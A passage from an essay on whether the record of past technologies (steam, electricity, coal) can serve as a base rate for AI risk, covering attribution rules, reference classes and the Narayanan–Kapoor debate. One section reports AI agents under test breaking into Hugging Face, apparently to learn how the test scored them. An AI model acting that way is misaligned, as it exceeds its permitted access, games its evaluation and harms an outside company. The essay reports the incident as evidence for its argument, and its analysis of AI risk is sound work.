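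The economists Bekar and colleagues offer a partial answer by listing six characteristics that a general-purpose technology must have, including many uses and no close substitutes. The economic historian Alexander Field had offered the felt-tip pen as an absurd example of a general-purpose invention, and they reply that the pen doesn't qualify because plenty of other things can write. The same test might exclude the pulley, though it's harder to see how it excludes the screw. Bekar and colleagues admit that some technologies fall just short and that the boundary is a matter of degree.

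They also mention scholars who recognize only steam, electrification and, more doubtfully, information technology as such technologies since the Industrial Revolution. Their own review offers two definitions. The narrower one requires many different uses, which excludes the railway, the motor vehicle and the aeroplane, since each does one thing for many customers. Leaving out the two kinds of ship and the printing press for the same reason cuts the list to 18. The table shows how each choice affects the estimates.

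| List | Entries | Blaming fuels | Blaming the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, electrification and information technology | 3 | 13% | 63% |
| Only technologies with many different uses | 18 | 3% | 18% |
| The 2005 list | 24 | 2% | 14% |
| The 2005 list plus Mokyr's screw, ball-bearing, pulley and lever | 28 | 2% | 12% |
| A hundred entries, with small devices making up the difference | 100 | 0.5% | 3% |

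The list of three leaves out the combustion engine, so blaming the machines for climate change counts against only two of the technologies on it. Someone who wanted a high estimate of AI risk could count only epoch-making inventions, and someone who wanted a low one could add lesser inventions such as ball-bearings. Both choices are defensible, but a list of a hundred would be hard to defend as a reference class for AI, because few people expect AI to be only about as important as ball-bearings.

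Recent technologies have also had less time to do harm. Five of the 24 (the computer, lean production, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology) arrived within roughly the last eighty years, and climate change took longer than that to show up in steam's record. Dropping them leaves 19 technologies and raises the three main estimates from 2%, 14% and 30% to 2.5%, 17.5% and 37.5%.

### Several marks from one warming

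The formula assumes that each technology is an independent trial. If several technologies are marked down for climate change, those marks aren't independent, because they all come from the same warming. Treating each mark as a separate failure would count one event several times.

Railways and steamships ran on steam engines, and cars and aeroplanes run on combustion engines, so the totals for those engines already include the vehicles' carbon dioxide. Marking the vehicles as well raises the number of marks from three to seven and the estimate from 14% to 30%, without adding any carbon dioxide to the total.

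The marks also share a cause, since for most of the period governments let people release carbon dioxide for free. If governments had taxed it heavily from 1850, steam, cars and electricity would all have better records. The seven marks therefore reflect how governments treated carbon dioxide much more than they reflect the inventions themselves.

The simplest correction is to merge the entries that share the harm. With all seven combined into one, the list has 18 entries and a single mark:

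$$\frac{1 + 0.5}{18 + 1} \approx 8\%$$

This is a fairer figure than 14% or 30% for someone who blames the machines, but it still isn't right, because the clean entries depend on one another too. Smelting led to bronze and then iron. Computers need electricity, and the internet needs computers. Bekar and colleagues prefer a long list partly because they want to study how general-purpose technologies overlap and interact. A long list suits that purpose, but its entries can't be treated as independent trials.

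Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of dependence. If every pair of entries has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ entries carry only as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for general-purpose technologies. With an invented value of 0.1, the 24 entries are worth about 7.3. Keeping the proportion of marks the same and putting 7.3 into the Beta formula gives these results:

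| Marks among the 24 | Estimate if independent | Estimate if $\rho$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 6% |
| 3 | 14% | 17% |
| 7 | 30% | 32% |

The estimates rise because less evidence pulls them away from the prior's 50%. The clean record is affected most, with its estimate tripling from 2% to 6%, so people who blame fossil fuels have as much reason to worry about dependence as people who blame machines. Merging the marked entries lowers the estimate for the machines, whereas allowing for dependence among all the entries raises it. Which correction is better depends on whether the harmless technologies were as closely tied to one another as the harmful ones, and I don't think anyone knows.

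### Manheim's list of five

A short list of broad transformations avoids some of this double counting. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* (Manheim 2026) argues that the largest technological changes hurt most of the people who lived through them, even when later generations gained. The essay uses ChatGPT's list of the five largest technological transformations in history, which are agriculture, writing, metallurgy, "the fossil-fuel industrial revolution", and a bundle of electricity, computing and telecommunications.

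Manheim's list puts climate change under the industrial revolution, in the same entry as steam, coal, factories, railways and economic growth. That marks one of the five entries and gives an estimate of 1.5/6, or 25%. The list is little help in settling whether steam engines, coal or growth is to blame, but the estimate is fairly robust because warming is counted once in each case. Blaming farming or electricity would add a second mark and raise the estimate to 42%.

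When he first asked ChatGPT about the near-term effects of each transformation, it listed only benefits. He then asked whether there was a plausible case that each had been bad at first for most of the people it affected, and got five such cases. He calls the second question "an admittedly leading question" and notes that ChatGPT's familiarity with his earlier work biases the answers further. So the five cases are good evidence of what a case against technology would look like, but not of how strong that case is.

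Manheim's test, whether a transformation was bad for most people at first, is also much easier to fail than a test for climate-scale harm. If all five transformations fail it, the formula gives 5.5/6, or 92%. In ChatGPT's reply, the case for iron is "less clean" because metal tools were useful straight away, and if iron isn't counted as a failure, the figure falls to 75%. Manheim doesn't calculate a rate himself, and warns that with so few cases and so many differences between them, our views about what is changing could easily outweigh the base rate.

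He also lists technologies that he thinks were good from the start, including vaccines, modern sanitation, infection control, refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles. Adding these six would give 11 entries and, with one mark for climate change, an estimate of 12.5%. Refrigeration might need its own mark, since the gases in early fridges damaged the ozone layer and warmed the planet.

A commenter on the essay thought electricity had a better record than Manheim allowed. The commenter argued that power lines and telephones had spread more smoothly than steam and factories, benefited the people they reached more quickly, and had fewer side effects for everyone else. Manheim agreed that the case against electrification was arguable, but thought electrification without information technology was a far smaller revolution. The commenter wasn't sure, and called electrification "in many ways"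 a corrective to the fossil-fuelled industry that came before it.

The commenter is probably right that electrification benefited its users. Someone who swapped a kerosene lamp for a bulb immediately got better light and cleaner air, while a power station elsewhere emitted the smoke. The claim that it benefited the climate is much weaker, because it isn't clear that the world would have emitted more without power stations.

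In Manheim's list, ChatGPT put AI at the end of the fifth entry, which starts with the telegraph, but elsewhere in the essay Manheim writes as though AI were the start of the next transformation. If AI belongs in the fifth entry, it is already part of the record, and the 25% is an estimate for whatever comes after AI rather than a base rate for AI itself.

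## Whether the rule used on past technologies can be used on AI

Anyone who uses the record of past technologies to forecast what AI will do should attribute benefits and harms by the same rule, and should apply that rule to AI as well as electricity. Almost everybody has difficulty doing both, because people tend to pick a rule while looking at a single harm.

### Credit for prosperity

If coal is to blame for the warming from power stations, it may also deserve the credit for electric light. If it does, electricity itself has done neither great harm nor great good. People who cite past technologies to reassure others about AI usually mean that those technologies made the world richer and did little damage. To claim both, they need a reason to credit the technologies with the wealth while blaming coal for the warming.

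The but-for test can give different answers for a harm and a benefit. In 1882 a river powered the electric lights at a paper mill in Appleton, while coal powered those of Edison's Pearl Street customers in lower Manhattan. Where a river was available, using water power instead of coal would have avoided the carbon dioxide and still provided the light, so by this test coal is to blame for the carbon dioxide but gets no credit for the light. Lower Manhattan had no waterfall, so without coal Edison's customers there would have had no electric light that year, and coal deserves some of the credit.

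Economic historians disagree about how much credit coal deserves for a whole economy's wealth. Clark and Jacks's figures suggest that doing without coal would have cost England in the 1860s perhaps 6% of its income. If so, coal deserves nearly all the blame for Britain's fossil carbon but fairly little credit for its wealth. Coal deserves far more credit if Wrigley is right that, without it, a shortage of land would have stopped the economy growing. So a person can consistently blame coal and credit the engines only if they accept Clark and Jacks's view over Wrigley's.

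People who blame the machines for climate change can easily apply the same rule to benefits and harms. They can credit steam with raising British output per worker and blame it for the coal it burned. People who blame growth barely have to adjust their view, because the growth they blame is also the prosperity. But they do have to stop crediting steam engines and power stations with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor come close to making this demand of AI companies. In their newsletter essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they write that developers ought morally to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones, but that the law has no tool to enforce this. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argues against making developers liable. Willison (2024) quotes his warning that if the makers of general-purpose tools are liable for harm, only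 big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to make them. Howard would instead regulate uses in areas such as health care and criminal justice.

If a model's maker isn't answerable for one customer's fraud, it is hard to see why the maker should get credit when another customer uses the model to design a drug. Howard could fairly reply that he is predicting what liability would do, not saying who deserves blame, but then his argument doesn't help someone compiling a safety record.

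Making developers pay for all the harm would break the symmetry too. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2% of the value their inventions created between 1948 and 2001. Customers got most of the rest. A developer who received 2% of the benefit but paid for all the harm would hold back tools that did far more good than harm. But developers receive their profits automatically, while other people bear the costs until a court or legislature makes the developer pay. The same was true of coal-fired power stations for most of their history.

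### One rule for the record and the forecast

A person who clears electricity says that the coal did the damage and the grid only delivered the energy. Similar reasoning would clear AI of most of the harms that people fear from it:

| Harm | Who or what takes the blame instead of AI |
|---|---|
| Criminals empty bank accounts with emails that a chatbot wrote | The criminals |
| A terrorist makes a virus with a chatbot's advice | The terrorist, and the firm that sold the DNA |
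| Companies replace their clerks with software | The companies |
| Data centres run on gas-fired power | The gas |

Under this rule, hardly any harm could count against AI. The forecast that AI will keep a clean record would almost certainly come true, but nobody could learn from it how likely they were to lose their savings or catch the virus. The low estimate that follows from blaming fossil fuels has the same defect, because it measures how often such technologies are blamed, not how often great harm follows them.

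The demand also applies to people who are worried about AI. If AI is to blame for whatever its users do, then the printing press deserves some of the blame for the witch trials, which printed manuals such as the *Malleus Maleficarum* encouraged, and the combustion engine is to blame for the use of getaway cars. Nearly every technology would then be blamed for something, and the record would be about as uninformative as one in which no technology was blamed for anything.

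To get round this, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend in *AI safety is not a model property* asking about marginal risk, the extra risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it. They cite a study they worked on with others, which found that openly released models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a substantial amount in fake sexual images of real people. The study is from 2024, and AI systems have become far better at hacking since, so the finding on software flaws needs redoing.

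Marginal risk is the but-for test with substitutes taken into account, and it can be used in the same way for past and future technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor use this reasoning when they decline to count a chatbot's help with bioweapons against AI. Applied to power stations, it makes electricity's share of the blame for climate change uncertain rather than zero.

The 2024 framework compares a new model with existing models as well as with older technology. If each release adds only a little risk to the one before, every release can pass the comparison with existing models while the total risk grows large, much as no single year of Victorian coal burning warmed the planet noticeably. Comparing a model with its predecessor makes sense for deciding whether to release it, since withholding it would not recall the others. But AI's overall safety record has to be compared with a world without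 AI.

Rules for assigning blame also change while a technology is in use. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that in the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Americans mostly blamed drivers until the 1960s, when Congress began setting safety standards for the vehicles themselves. Deaths per mile driven were already falling and have dropped by about three quarters since then. A forecaster in 1920 who counted only the deaths that people then blamed on cars would have predicted that cars would cause few deaths.

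Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast transport with social media. After a crash, investigators can usually find out whether the vehicle failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. For the second kind, there may be no record of harm because nobody can prove it, and climate change shows that a harm can be large long before it can be proved.

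### What follows when a technology arrives

A forecaster can object that none of this matters. People who ask whether AI will be safe want to know what will happen once it enters the world as it is, with its existing companies, criminals, laws and fuels. They aren't asking who will deserve the blame. Written as a formula, the chance of a harm $H$ after a technology $T$ arrives is

$$P(H \mid T) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(H \mid T, c)$$

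where each $c$ is one set of circumstances in which people might use it.

Suppose a forecaster in 1880 wants to know how likely electrification is to lead to great harm. She puts an 80% chance on coal staying cheap and untaxed, in which case great harm is 90% likely. Otherwise people mostly use rivers and other clean sources, and great harm is 5% likely. With these invented numbers, the total probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 73%. Even if a historian later persuades everyone that coal was to blame, 73% was still the right answer to her question.

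Climate change belongs in the record of past technologies used in arguments about AI, even if fossil fuels caused it. Engines and power stations were introduced when coal was cheap and the harm from burning it fell on strangers and later generations. The result is evidence of how people handle a useful technology under those conditions. That evidence is relevant to AI because companies now compete hard and can leave others to bear some of the harm they cause, though the circumstances are not the same.

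The best reply is that when causes are separable, governments can regulate them separately. In the invented example, a tax on coal that cut the chance of cheap coal from 80% to 30% would lower the chance of harm from 73% to about 31%, and the city would keep its electricity. Someone who blamed electricity for the warming might have restricted electricity instead, which would have been a bad mistake. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal-fired station in September 2024 while keeping its electricity supply. Oil companies also removed lead from petrol without drivers having to give up their cars.

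Separability is a strong reason to identify the separate causes, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome, because someone still has to regulate them. Britain's first public coal-fired power station opened in 1882, and its last closed 142 years later. American garages began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and doctors warned about lead poisoning within a couple of years, but the last country to stop selling it for cars, Algeria, did so only in 2021. A forecaster can accept the reply's whole argument about separability and still include the slowness of governments in $P(c)$.

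The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very quickly, gives another reason for caution in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper responds to Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that hospitals and courts adopt AI slowly. It argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any decision by their institutions. If the argument is right, the circumstances that matter for AI are those of its least careful users. The same was true of coal, since one country's restraint did not stop another from burning it.

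### Defences downstream of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think the causes of AI's harms can be separated, and they base their advice on misuse on that view. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that the main defences should be downstream of the model, at the places where an attacker has to use its output.

Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into giving away a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because the malicious part is usually the web page that the email links to, which the model isn't given. It could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all. Giving it enough information about the user to judge would create a new target for thieves. So they would rely on email filters, browser warnings, secure operating systems and staff training,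 which have improved over decades of use against human criminals. For biological weapons, they would have suppliers screen orders of DNA and dangerous materials.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan argue against restricting what AI companies may release. Thompson thinks that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that its makers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such measures burden companies that are "not directly responsible for the harms". They also think the measures would gain little time, since the best freely downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which governments can track, but nothing comparable limits AI.

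They draw on past technologies here too. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein's first draft of a bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software, which later made online banking possible. When worms began spreading through the internet, people responded with better software and faster repairs, and nobody had to restrict access to computers.

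Dynamite, which Narayanan and Kapoor also cite as a technology that led governments to expand surveillance, supports their argument less. Americans now need a federal licence or permit to buy explosives. This restricts sellers and quarry owners who have done nothing wrong, yet hardly anyone objects. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that dynamite can be locked up, unlike a file that is already on thousands of computers.

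Direct responsibility is a poor guide to where governments should act. A mining company doesn't burn the coal it sells, so it is not directly responsible for the carbon dioxide. Economists still often recommend taxing coal at the mine, because a country has few mines and millions of chimneys. Narayanan and Kapoor treat directness as one of three considerations, and they also object to taking emergency powers and to acting before a harm has appeared. A coal tax in 1900 would have counted as extraordinary on that last ground, since nobody could then have shown that the planet was warming.

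Downstream defences suit harms that have to pass through a few places. Nearly all email goes through servers that can filter it, and a limited number of companies make DNA to order. Carbon dioxide passes through no such place after it leaves the chimney, so the remedy for warming has to be mostly upstream, in the choice of fuel. Some harms from AI are probably like carbon dioxide in this respect. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to admitting this in *AI safety is not a model property*, where they write that downstream defences place a great burden on the rest of society, for instance because everyone must now learn to doubt realistic photographs and videos.

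The 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls the American government's record on this kind of preparation underwhelming, and warns that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. So governments may be able to regulate the separate causes of AI's harms, but by the essay's account they have yet to do most of that work.

### Systems that pursue goals

Some people think the comparison with past technologies fails because AI systems may look for ways around regulation, which coal does not do. Freitas-Groff, who compares AI with known threats such as asteroids and supernovas, writes that AI able to outperform people generally "is agential" and so probably more damaging than an accident. On this view, an attribution rule designed for fuels and engines leaves out the most important factor, the AI's own agency. An engine's harm depends on what people feed it and do with it, whereas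 a system with its own aims could cause harm that no user or company intended.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its makers' intentions, a speculative risk. They expect companies to test systems on less important tasks first and redesign any that behave badly. They would rely largely on the same downstream defences for the failures that remain.

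They have a good answer to the point about goals, which is that burglars and hackers have goals too. Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious emails. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, whether the attacker is a person or a program. Security engineers have spent decades designing for opponents who keep trying, so a downstream defence doesn't fail just because an opponent pursues goals.

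The rule might fail against an opponent much more capable than the defenders. The AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and eventually to become so capable that calculations about what it "can't possibly do" are worthless. One of the six claims the project disputes is that control is enough without alignment. The disagreement is therefore about how capable AI will become, and how fast. The history of steam and electricity offers little evidence on this, because neither technology could improve itself.

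The two camps have said where they think the comparison with past technologies stops. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor and three members of the AI Futures Project agree that AI is a normal technology before "strong AGI", meaning systems that do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if anyone built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, it would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI that soon is unlikely, while the other three think it more likely than not. All five say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that today's systems should not control anything critical.

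Both camps would accept past technologies as a rough guide for a forecast that covers only AI short of strong AGI. For a forecast to 2100, past technologies can be a guide only if one assumes that strong AGI will arrive slowly or not at all.

Someone who believes AI is abnormal can still accept Narayanan and Kapoor's policies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that their policy conclusions may be correct, but argues that they follow better from the premise that AI is abnormal, because that makes it more urgent to keep improving defences.

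### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI described the break-in the next month in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately in August and concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scoring them.

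The breach could be blamed on AI, OpenAI or network security. All three pass the but-for test, since a less capable system, a more careful developer or a tighter network would each presumably have prevented it. Unlike phishing, the breach can't be blamed on a malicious user, because there wasn't one.

Compilers of safety records count boiler explosions against steam power even when the owner was careless, and by that precedent the breach counts against AI. One could instead argue that OpenAI is to blame because it chose to run the test and had a duty to contain it. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay supports this argument, since it assigns developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents. Blaming the network is the least convincing of the three options, because every network has weaknesses and people don't usually excuse a break-in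 because the target was poorly secured.

The breach also fits awkwardly with two claims in that essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than while companies develop it, but these agents did their damage during a test. They also expected early testing to expose bad behaviour before a system could do much harm. The test did expose it, but the agents attacked an outside company in the process. Narayanan and Kapoor might answer that the harm was limited and that OpenAI now knows what to fix, which is how they expect safety to improve.

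One breach is far too small to count as a mark against AI by any threshold that climate change meets. It matters to the safety-record argument because of how people assign the blame. If they blame this breach on OpenAI's mistakes and the next on another company's poor security, AI's record could stay clean through a long series of incidents. Steam's record would also look much better if people had blamed each explosion only on the boiler's maker.

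### Reference-class tennis

Each side in an argument about AI risk can pick the past cases that suit it. Optimists cite electricity and the internet, pessimists cite the animals that died out after humans arrived, and neither side changes its mind. Critics of forecasting from past cases call this exchange reference-class tennis. People can choose attribution rules in a similar way, so that an optimist blames coal for climate change and a pessimist blames the engine.

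Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but "not all that damning". He argues that people can still judge some classes more plausible than others, and that the spread of the estimates shows what range is reasonable. Most importantly, he says, the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people use past cases to end a discussion, and Freitas-Groff replies that past cases should start one.

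His results make the dependence easy to see. These are his average estimates of the chance of human extinction over fifty years, by class:

| Class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Newly intelligent species | 6.7% | 0.5% |

Either intelligent species or inventions look most alarming, depending on the kind of average used, because a geometric mean gives more weight to very low estimates. The estimate for each class also depends on which cases are counted. About half of the world's species of very large animals died out after humans spread, so the figure is 50% if humans are the only relevant case. Freitas-Groff also divides it by the eight living species of great ape, since the others caused no extinctions that he knows of, and gets about 6%. Dividing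 by some 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

This weakens his first answer, because judging one class more plausible than another does not narrow the estimate much when a single class can yield 50% or 0.1%. His point about revealing what people rely on is stronger. Someone who says 0.1% has to explain why lemurs are relevant to AI, and other people can then judge the explanation.

A rule for assigning blame should treat harms and benefits alike, and should apply to AI as it does to past technologies. An optimist who blames coal rather than the steam engine for climate change has to say whether coal also gets the credit for making us rich, and whether AI is likewise blameless when a criminal uses a chatbot. A pessimist who blames the engine has to credit it with the prosperity too, and accept that printing is partly to blame for the harms it made possible. Each could also be asked to name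 in advance a harm they would count against AI and one they would not. An optimist who can't think of any harm that would count is predicting only how people will assign blame, not whether harm will occur.

Freitas-Groff's weighting gives both of them reason for caution. He thinks advanced AI fits most obviously among past inventions, but he gives that class far less weight in his overall estimate than intelligent species or known extinction threats because he finds it much less informative.
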